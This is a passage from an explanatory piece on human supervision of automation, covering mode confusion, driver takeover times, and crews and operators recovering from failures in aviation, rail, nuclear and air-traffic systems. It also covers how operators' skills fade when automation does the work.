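But pilots may not look at the mode indications. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator while the researchers tracked their eye movements. The pilots watched speed, height and other basic readings far more than the mode indications. They often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes saw a change without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Adding more mode information in the same place would probably do little to solve this.

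A warning about the result, such as low speed, can alert operators even if they don't understand what mode the automation is in. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess a spoken or other audible low-speed warning, which might have alerted the Amsterdam crew before the stall warning did. Such a warning helps only if it doesn't depend on the input that has failed. Lion Air 610 had one, and it announced "airspeed low" while the captain's display showed 306 knots, because the faulty angle sensor had corrupted the calculation of the minimum safe speed.

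Having fewer modes would give pilots less to confuse, but they use most of the existing ones, and removing modes may mean more work by hand. Designers can sometimes make modes easier to tell apart instead. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the display to show descent rates with four digits so that they no longer resembled angles. Neither approach would have helped the Lion Air crew, because MCAS was not a mode they could select or see.

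Alerts for disagreeing sensors can fail because of ordinary software errors. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display a message when its two angle sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Lion Air was not among them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020.

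The message alone would not have solved the pilots' problem, because its procedure gave them nothing to do. They would still have had to discover that a system they did not know about was using the bad reading. KNKT makes a stronger case that the message would have helped the mechanics. If the previous night's crew had seen and reported it, the matching maintenance task would have led them to check the sensor before the fatal flight.

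Comparing two sensors also can't show which one is wrong. Designers can add a third and let the computer reject the odd one out, but two of the three may fail in the same way. On a Lufthansa Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014, two of the three angle sensors froze at similar angles, and the flight computers lowered the nose in response. The crew recovered by switching off some of the air data computers.

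*Limits on authority* are the remedy that depends least on anyone understanding what the system is doing. If a pilot can always overpower an automatic system, its wrong actions need not be fatal, even if nobody can explain them. But a system with limited authority may be too weak to help when the danger is real. Boeing raised the authority of MCAS because it was extending the system to lower speeds, and the safety tests were not updated to match.

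### Regaining control before finding the cause

The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett questions whether crews need to work out the cause of a failure before they act. On this view, the immediate task is to stabilize the system, often by switching off the automation and doing its work by hand. The crew can look for the cause later if they have time, or leave the automation off and let maintenance staff find the fault. Whether a sensor, the software or an actuator failed often makes no difference to the person at the controls.

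The Lion Air crew that survived is good evidence for this. They got the explanation wrong, but they cut off the electric trim, flew by hand and landed safely. The crews who switched off a malfunctioning throttle on other 737s did not need to know about the 27-foot condition either. By contrast, the first officer of Lion Air 610 spent much of the flight on a diagnostic checklist while the captain struggled to keep the aircraft level.

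However, people still need to know enough to choose the right switch. On Lion Air 610, the autopilot was already off, which was one of the conditions for MCAS to activate. Pilots who believed they were flying by hand had little reason to look for more automation to disconnect. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the autopilot had disconnected by itself, so the crew could not switch it off.

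The switch must also leave people with the controls they need. On earlier 737s, pilots could disconnect the automatic trim and still use the electric trim switches on their control columns. On the MAX, either cutout switch disabled both, and the Ethiopian crew had only a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn.

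## Taking over control

A supervisor has to take the controls and use them well to stabilise a system before diagnosing it. Researchers call this transfer of control from machine to person a *takeover*. Most experiments on takeovers concern cars, where a takeover may last only a few seconds.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading messages on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. The car chimes because the lane markings are about to end. The driver has to hear the chime, recognise it as a call to act, look up, and work out where the car is in relation to the lane and the traffic. The driver also has to put down the phone, take hold of the wheel and move their feet to the pedals. The driver then decides whether to steer, brake or just hold the lane, and acts. The steering and speed may take several more seconds to settle. Some of these steps overlap, so a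 driver can start steering before knowing where to go.

In this example the machine requests the takeover. Conditional automation (Level 3) is meant to work this way: the car monitors the road, the driver may do something else, and the car has to alert the driver when a takeover is needed. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Under partial automation (Level 2), drivers often have to start the takeover themselves when they notice that the car is drifting or isn't slowing down. They may take most of the available time to notice the problem, or they may never notice it.

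A takeover request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests with two real vehicles in which the steering assistance reached its limits and the car left its lane. On average, the request came 0.56 seconds before the car left the lane in one vehicle and 0.47 seconds before in the other. A driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

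### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times, one for each group or condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers got a 60-second countdown.

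The table shows how takeover times differed between conditions within the same experiments. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 seconds |
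| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 seconds |

Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly because they use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how quickly drivers want to act, so an average of 2.72 seconds doesn't measure how much time they need.

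Several features of the experiments make the average takeover time shorter than it would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. A car owner may get the first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful driving. The averages also leave out participants who never responded.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, emphasizes how much drivers vary. Takeover times are skewed, with most near the fast end but some far longer than average. A system designed around the average time will therefore not give slower drivers enough time to take over.

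At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in the San Antonio crash, a car covers 33.4 metres every second. The distances in the table are for a driver who then brakes to a stop, either hard (7 metres per second squared) or more gently (3 metres per second squared).

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered by then | Total distance with hard braking | Total distance with gentler braking |
|---|---|---|---|
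| 2 seconds | 67 metres | 146 metres | 253 metres |
| 3 seconds | 100 metres | 180 metres | 286 metres |
| 7 seconds | 234 metres | 313 metres | 420 metres |

Suppose the car requests a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle, which is then 234 metres away. Hard braking takes about 80 metres, so a driver who brakes without steering has to start within about 4.6 seconds. A driver who starts after 2.7 seconds stops with more than 60 metres to spare, while one who starts after 5 seconds hits the vehicle at about 48 km/h. If takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a typical skewed (log-normal) distribution, about 7 drivers in 100 will start too late.

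Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments with distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers consider it too short for most drivers in real conditions, and one in which they consider it too long at 80 km/h. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these budgets leave 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the average takeover time in the same studies. But drivers may take very early requests for false alarms and ignore them.

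Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. This seems sensible for a planned handover, such as at the end of a mapped motorway, but it is harder to do for a sudden obstacle. At 33.4 metres a second, a 15-second budget requires the car to detect the problem half a kilometre ahead. A time budget also doesn't help with a failure that the car does not detect.

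### Why a fast reaction can be a poor takeover

People react fastest when a collision is close, so a short takeover time may be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with a heavy mental workload or little time reacted quickly but then braked or steered too hard.

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, but choosing a good path through traffic takes thought. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews evidence that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back sooner, but did not necessarily drive better afterwards. In a 2021 study by Agrawal and Peeta, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on the quality of the car's path, while mental stress made the results worse. One possible reason is that what drivers are aware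 of before a takeover request is mostly an uneventful road. They still have to understand the new problem, and stress leaves them less capacity to do that.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, however, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and analysed 6,206 others. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the system off.

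The researchers then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five.

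These figures do not show that most of the takeovers went badly. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. By Wang and Zhou's formula, the time to collision starts to rise only if the driver slows, relative to the car ahead, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 2.5 metres per second squared. Braking at half that rate is just enough to avoid contact. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision falls at first, but the car ends up 15 metres behind the other.

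The recordings show that the risk often peaks when the driver is already in control, so a carmaker that counts a takeover as successful once the driver touches the brake will often miss the most dangerous part. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the time remaining after the driver's first input from three to six seconds. Drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the limit the researchers set.

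### Silent failures in partly automated cars

Drivers who get no request to take over have to decide for themselves that the automation is wrong, and watching the road is not always enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues report three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the object.

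Instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. They saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track, and might have acted sooner on a public road. Even so, the result shows a limit of driver monitoring, because a camera would have correctly classified these drivers as attentive.

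In a simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 23 to 36 to drive along a country road with oncoming traffic and overtake slower vehicles. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so participants could only steer. Each completed one manual trial and eight automated ones of about 100 seconds. At some point in every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle and would have hit it if the driver had done nothing.

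Four of the automated trials used *shared control*, in which driver and machine push on the steering wheel at the same time and the car follows the combined force. The other four used *traded control*, in which the machine steers until the driver pushes hard enough to take over, and gradually resumes steering once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the car began to turn | Shorter with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations |
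| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer with shared control, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Greatest steering force the driver used | Lower with shared control, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Number of takeovers | Higher with shared control, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Smoothness of the drive | No clear difference |

The largest differences are the hardest to interpret because a reaction was defined differently in the two modes. Under shared control, it began when the driver's force first opposed the machine's, whereas under traded control it began when the driver's force took authority away from the machine. Hands resting on a wheel resist as soon as the machine turns it, so the definitions may account for part of the gap in reaction time. They also affect the count of takeovers. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way in both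 modes. It also favours shared control, but by much less.

The researchers warned all participants that the system was still in development, that it might cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. The study had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning helped. The system also failed every couple of minutes, which gave participants good reason to stay ready. In Victor's study, the car drove reliably for half an hour before the conflict, which is closer to what owners of such cars experience.

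In the simulator, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, the reverse of what George and colleagues expected. Late reactions may require larger corrections, which could make drivers feel more in control. Whatever the reason, asking drivers whether they feel in control seems a poor way to find out whether they can take over in time.

### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two first officers were flying. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling.

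The crew's task was easier than it must have seemed. The aircraft was flying normally, and at least one speed display was correct again after about half a minute. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilots needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The first officer in the right-hand seat took the controls almost at once, an excellent takeover time by the usual measure in driving studies. But the first officer also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb steeply and lose speed.

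| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The first officer takes over and raises the nose, and a stall warning sounds briefly |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft reaches almost 38,000 feet, then starts to fall |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

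The first officers noticed that they had lost the speed readings but did not carry out the procedure for this. Neither mentioned the stall warning. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and the pilot flying held the nose up for most of the descent.

The cockpit made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings of the angle between wing and airflow as invalid, and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. At times, guidance bars on the display also indicated that the nose should go up. Because the two pilots' control sticks were not linked, the other first officer could not feel what the pilot flying was doing.

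The BEA found that surprise played a large part in the rough handling after the autopilot disconnected and made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening. Neither first officer had been trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude. The BEA recommended such training, along with simulator exercises that surprise crews. It also asked regulators to consider a display of the angle between the wing and the airflow.

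The finding on startle is inferred from recordings of what the pilots said and did. Startle convincingly explains the first pull on the stick, but explains less well why the pilot kept the nose up for minutes. The misleading warning and the guidance bars explain that better, and lack of training helps explain both. The BEA had also studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbuses of the same family temporarily lost their speed readings in cruise. All of those crews kept control, so airline pilots are well able to manage the takeover, but clearly not every crew could do it unprepared.

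### Interventions that make things worse

On Air France 447, the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly the plane manually. People can also override automation that is working, or respond to a failure by disabling the wrong system.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires an attentive driver. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 16 July. Data from the car showed that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 113 km/h (70 mph) on a residential road with a 48 km/h (30 mph) limit.

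The findings support Tesla's statement that the driver's action caused the crash, but they don't establish whether that action was deliberate. If the driver pressed the pedal by mistake, the car responded to an unintended command. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is also investigating the crash.

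TransAsia Flight 235 crashed in Taipei in February 2015 after the captain shut down the wrong engine. Shortly after takeoff, a faulty automatic system turned the right propeller's blades edge-on to the air, so the propeller stopped producing thrust. The captain switched off the autopilot, reduced power on the healthy left engine and then shut it down. The aircraft stalled, and 43 of the 58 people aboard died. A slower response would have been safer, because the aircraft could fly on one engine and was still climbing.

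At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators overrode automation that was responding correctly. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading level reading led the operators to believe that the system held too much water. They cut the flow, and part of the reactor core melted.

### When a machine should limit or delay an override

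These accidents are a good argument for letting machines reject some commands, as Airbus airliners already do. In their normal mode, the flight computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. That protection would have prevented the stall on Air France 447, but it depended on the airspeed readings that the ice had corrupted. On the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao, a similar protection was still active and lowered the nose because of frozen sensors. Because such limits are only as reliable as their measurements, pilots also need a deliberate way to override them, such as the switches the Lufthansa crew used.

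Delaying the takeover is useful when there is time to spare. German nuclear plants follow a 30-minute rule, which requires the automatic systems to be able to handle an accident for the first half hour without operator action. This gives the operators time to find out what is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the control system could have kept the pumps running until a second measurement, such as how close the coolant was to boiling, confirmed that there was enough water. The extra check would have added little risk, since too much water for a few minutes was much less dangerous than too little.

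A car at motorway speed travels 33 metres in one second, so it should respond to the brake immediately. There is usually less reason for it to respond to the accelerator at once. Drivers sometimes need to speed up to clear a junction or get out of someone's way, but on a residential street they hardly ever need to go faster than twice the limit. While the automation is engaged, a car could cap the speed at that level until the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. This would help if a driver fainted with a foot on the pedal. With a cap this high, a 10 mph error in the stored speed limit, like the one in the Philadelphia Ford, would not matter much. But the cap would need testing, because a frightened driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may well press it twice and so remove the cap.

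Limiting the driver's steering is more difficult, since the driver's correction may be the only protection against a silent failure. In George and colleagues' experiment, participants said that steering forces against their intention made them feel less in control. If a car fails to detect a motorcycle and resists the driver's attempt to steer away, it hinders the correction needed to avoid a collision.

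Designers also have to decide when the automation may take control back. Participants in the same experiment complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the automatic throttle undid the first officer's attempt to add power. After an emergency override, the safer default is for the automation to stay off until the person switches it back on.

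## Recovering the system and keeping the skills to do it

A supervisor who has taken control still has to bring the system back to a safe and useful state. This can take hours, often in *degraded operation*, with some of the automation lost or untrustworthy. It requires skills that supervisors rarely use day to day because the automation normally does the work.

### Detecting, explaining and correcting

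*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides the work into detecting an error, understanding it and correcting it. People don't have to do these in order. The operator of the chemical tank noticed the rising temperature, shut off the steam by hand and only later found out that the valve had stuck.

Stabilising the process often comes first because it keeps changing while people look for an explanation. As Pritchett argues, they can find the cause later if they have time.

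Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, found that pilots in a simulator noticed disturbances late and seldom diagnosed them. The pilots often relied on generic, inefficient ways of recovering. Late detection is the more serious weakness because it uses up time that any recovery needs. An inefficient recovery may be good enough if there is time to spare.

### A power failure at Seattle's control centre

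EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, has a structured set of questions for thinking through such recoveries in advance, called the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT). *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004) describes the tool, which draws on earlier research and interviews with 31 staff at four European centres. A group takes a possible failure and works through its context and cause, the functions lost, the aircraft exposed, the recovery and the outcome. RAFT's developers recommended further work to test it.

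In one case, on 15 January 1999, the centre that controls high-altitude air traffic around Seattle lost power for less than a second during a routine test of the power supply. Its computers had to restart, and the main radar displays, the backup displays and the computer-based communication system all stopped working.

Controllers could hardly have missed this failure, but others are harder to notice. Some of the European controllers had seen the labels of two aircraft swap places on the screen, which leaves a display that looks normal but is wrong.

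Recovery also depends on what *fallback* exists, meaning a simpler system or method that replaces the lost one. The Seattle controllers restored limited service within a few minutes using a hard-wired emergency radio and paper strips for tracking each flight. The radio still worked because it did not depend on the computers, whereas the same interruption had disabled the backup displays.

A fallback usually handles less traffic than the system it replaces. With radar, controllers typically keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. Without it, they rely on position reports and may need ten minutes between aircraft on the same route, which is 80 nautical miles at 480 knots. One height on one route can then take 6 aircraft an hour, compared with a theoretical 96 under radar. Real traffic is never that dense, so the actual loss is smaller, but controllers still have to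 turn flights away. Aircraft already in the area are also too close together for the new rule. Controllers can separate these by height much faster than they can widen the gaps to 80 nautical miles.

At Seattle, normal service returned in stages. The communication system took more than half an hour to reload, and the radar displays returned to different sectors after 45 to 75 minutes. A controller whose display has returned may still have to hand aircraft to a neighbour who can accept only widely spaced traffic. Restarting the failed machine may also be the quickest part of the recovery. When the flight data system at West Drayton, near London, failed in June 2000, recovery took several hours, mainly because linked communication systems had also failed and staff had to rebuild their data.

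In RAFT, controllers work out how the failure affects traffic and keep the aircraft apart while engineers diagnose and repair the fault. A control centre can therefore stabilise the traffic and look for the cause of the failure at the same time, provided the two groups keep each other informed. A pilot or driver working alone has to do one before the other.

The four centres in the interviews were unevenly prepared. Only two had procedures for failures of the control system. One of these issued "fallback briefs", which set out the effects of each foreseeable fault and the steps to take, with different versions for controllers and their supervisors. In two centres, only the older controllers had learned to separate aircraft without radar. One centre told new controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible and did not train them for it. Staff at a second thought it unlikely but possible,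 and staff at a third had often experienced it with an earlier system. The interviews are more than twenty years old, so they don't show how well controllers are prepared now.

### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged fuel tanks, wiring and hydraulics. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report on the accident in 2013.

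The captain, Richard de Crespigny, stabilised the aircraft first. He set the autopilot to hold the height and heading, and expected the automatic thrust to slow the aircraft as it levelled off. When it didn't, he pulled back the thrust levers himself. The crew then asked for a holding area close to Singapore, so they could land quickly if the situation got worse.

The aircraft's monitoring system was producing a long series of fault messages, each with its own procedure, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. When they got a message about a fuel imbalance, they decided against moving fuel between tanks because they didn't know which parts of the fuel system were intact. The crew of Air Transat Flight 236 had responded to a similar message by feeding fuel into a leak. De Crespigny later wrote that the number of failures became overwhelming, so he asked instead which systems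 still worked.

The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who was also a pilot pointed out that the tail camera view on the entertainment screens seemed to show fluid leaking from the wing.

The aircraft was about 50 tonnes above its maximum landing weight, and some of its brakes and wing surfaces were not fully working. The crew's landing software produced no result until they corrected the assumptions about the runway. It then predicted that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. Before the approach, they tested by hand whether the aircraft still responded properly, and did so again as they extended the flaps. The autopilot disconnected on the approach, and at about 1,000 feet de Crespigny left it off and flew the rest by hand. The aircraft landed nearly two hours after takeoff and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

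The recovery continued on the ground. The crew could not shut down one engine, and fuel was leaking near hot brakes. Evacuating by slide would have sent passengers into that area, so the crew kept them aboard until firefighters had covered the fuel with foam. Nobody on the aircraft was hurt.

Several things made this possible. The cockpit held five pilots instead of the usual three, because one captain was assessing de Crespigny and another was supervising the assessor. One could fly while others worked through the messages, calculated the landing or inspected the damage. Fuel and good weather gave them time. They had enough training and experience to question a procedure and fly by hand. Above all, the aircraft remained controllable with three engines running.

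No one can say which of these the crew could have done without. Three pilots might also have landed safely, though probably with less checking. The crew was also lucky that a brief fire inside a fuel tank went out by itself. The flight is good evidence that skilled people can recover from failures that no single checklist covers, but it doesn't show that an ordinary crew with ten minutes could do the same.

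### The Talerddig collision

On 21 October 2024, a train from Shrewsbury was due to stop at Talerddig, in Wales, to let another train go by. It was meant to wait in a passing loop, a short stretch of second track on a single-track line, but the rails were slippery and it could not stop. The driver was alone in the cab and had about two minutes to act. The train ran on for about 1,080 metres and hit the other train head-on at 39 km/h. One passenger died, and four people suffered serious injuries.

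RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) explains why two separate systems for putting sand on the rails did not help. The first should have released sand automatically when the wheels began to slide during braking, but it delivered none. This was a silent failure because the cab had no indicator of whether sand was flowing.

Staff had tested the automatic sander twice the day before by pressing a button underneath the train, and sand came out both times. But the button's circuit bypassed a switch and a relay that RAIB later found to be faulty. The test therefore showed that the hoses were clear and the valve worked, but not that the sander would respond to sliding wheels. RAIB concluded that one or both electrical faults had probably disabled the automatic sander. According to its simulations, a working one would have stopped the train at, or very slightly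 beyond, the intended place.

The second system was an emergency sander, which the driver could start by striking a plunger once the emergency brakes were on. It worked when RAIB tested it after the accident. The table shows the simulated effect of using it at different moments.

| When the driver strikes the plunger | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| As the emergency brakes come on | The train stops just beyond its intended position |
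| On passing the intended position | It stops just beyond the end of the loop |
| On leaving the loop, 18 seconds later | It stops just beyond the marker where the other train was due to wait |
| 75 seconds after passing the intended position | The trains probably still collide, but this one is down to about 14 km/h |

The simulations used less sand than the real device delivered, so they probably understate its effect. The driver had roughly half a minute between the first two moments in the table, based on the train's speeds and distances.

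The driver noticed that the train was sliding and phoned the signaller to report it, but did not use the plunger. The driver told RAIB that using it had not come to mind. In the driver's experience, grip usually improved after a while, and the train was slowing. If it had kept slowing at that rate, it could have stopped shortly after leaving the loop. But the track beyond was steep and exceptionally slippery, and the train stopped slowing. By then the driver's attention was on the call.

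The driver had qualified in March 2022 and knew from an earlier job as a maintenance technician that the emergency sander existed. The train company said the driver would have been trained to use it, but the driver remembered no such training and had never used it. The company's assessments included questions about when and how to use the sander, but answering those is much easier than remembering a rarely used device while a train is sliding. RAIB's survey found that other drivers were still unclear about when they had to use it.

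Drivers couldn't easily practise at work, because staff had to take the train out of service to recharge the device after each use. A simulator would have solved this. Network Rail, which runs the track, had provided one when it introduced a new signalling system on the line, but the simulator fell into disuse and was later scrapped. RAIB calls the training only a "possible" underlying factor, which is fair, since nobody can show that a practised driver would have struck the plunger in time. But striking the plunger was a single movement that worked whatever had disabled the automatic sander, so it was well suited to practice.

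The company has since rewired the test button to include the switch and the relay, and has briefed drivers on the emergency sander. RAIB recommended that the company review how it trains drivers for emergencies, including emergency calls and sanding.

### What happens to unused skills

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Long periods of monitoring can leave an experienced operator controlling the process like a beginner. This loss of skill also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

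Bainbridge argues that people also retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and that they remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. In 1983, many automated plants had supervisors who were former manual operators and still had their old skills. Bainbridge warned that later generations would never have acquired those skills.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without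 a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The study did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Mind-wandering might also be a sign of a less able pilot. The pattern still matters for recovery because the weaker skills are the ones a crew needs to work out what has gone wrong.

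Manual control skills may also fade more than the results from these 16 pilots suggest. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with less practice, especially those on long-haul routes with few landings, flew less precisely. Recent practice is a plausible reason for the difference, though long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly.

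The best-known evidence from medicine comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, measuring the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

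| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

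Loss of skill is one explanation, but the design can't separate it from other changes over the same period. There were no comparison centres without AI. The number of examinations rose 74 per cent, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. If the AI helped and only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one might expect the rate with AI to be at least as high as the original 28.4 per cent. The last row of the table shows that it was lower, which adds to the doubt, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

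Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their ability but looked less carefully when the system was off. Retraining would help doctors who had lost ability, but not necessarily those who were looking less carefully. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations before and after they start using AI, and by introducing the system at some centres later than at others. The study gives hospitals a reason to monitor unaided performance, but it does not establish that three months of AI use makes experienced doctors less skilled.

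### Practice at work and in simulators

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for the loss of manual skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow. One of the European control centres had its controllers use the backup telephone system twice a month. O'Hara and Higgins list skill loss among the problems that adaptive automation might ease, since it can return work to the operator.

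This kind of practice uses the real equipment and costs little, but it mostly covers normal conditions. A pilot who flies a smooth approach by hand on a clear day does not learn to recognise a false airspeed reading. Regular manual work also may not be enough to preserve skill. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without the AI after it was introduced, far more manual work than most airline pilots get, and their skill may still have declined.

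Simulators can present failures that would be too dangerous or too expensive to create in service. Bainbridge considers a very primitive simulator adequate for learning the basic behavior of a process, and simple pictures adequate for faults that show in a steady set of readings. Faults that show as changes over time need a simulator that displays those changes, and training fast, accurate reactions needs one that closely matches the real equipment. For the emergency sander, a simple mock-up of the cab with a working plunger might have been enough to teach the movement. Practice at noticing that a train is not slowing as it should would need a more realistic simulation.

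Staff also need time away from their regular duties to train. One of the European centres had just enough controllers to fill its working positions, so it struggled to release them for simulator training.

### Surprise and general strategies

Pilots in regular training often know which failure is coming. In 2013, Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their required training: a stall, a sudden dangerous change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. They had practised responding to these emergencies more than recognising when a response was needed.

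In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested surprise training with 20 pilots. Half practised handling faults in a varied and unpredictable order, and the others in a predictable one. The first group did better in a later test with a surprising new problem. This is direct evidence for surprise training, but the group was small and was tested in a simulator. The study also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, which matters because pilots often go years before they face a real failure.

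Operators cannot rehearse faults that no one has foreseen, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For example, a simulator can present unlikely events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either. Operators are in the control room partly to fill those gaps, so Bainbridge finds it ironic to train them mainly to follow instructions.

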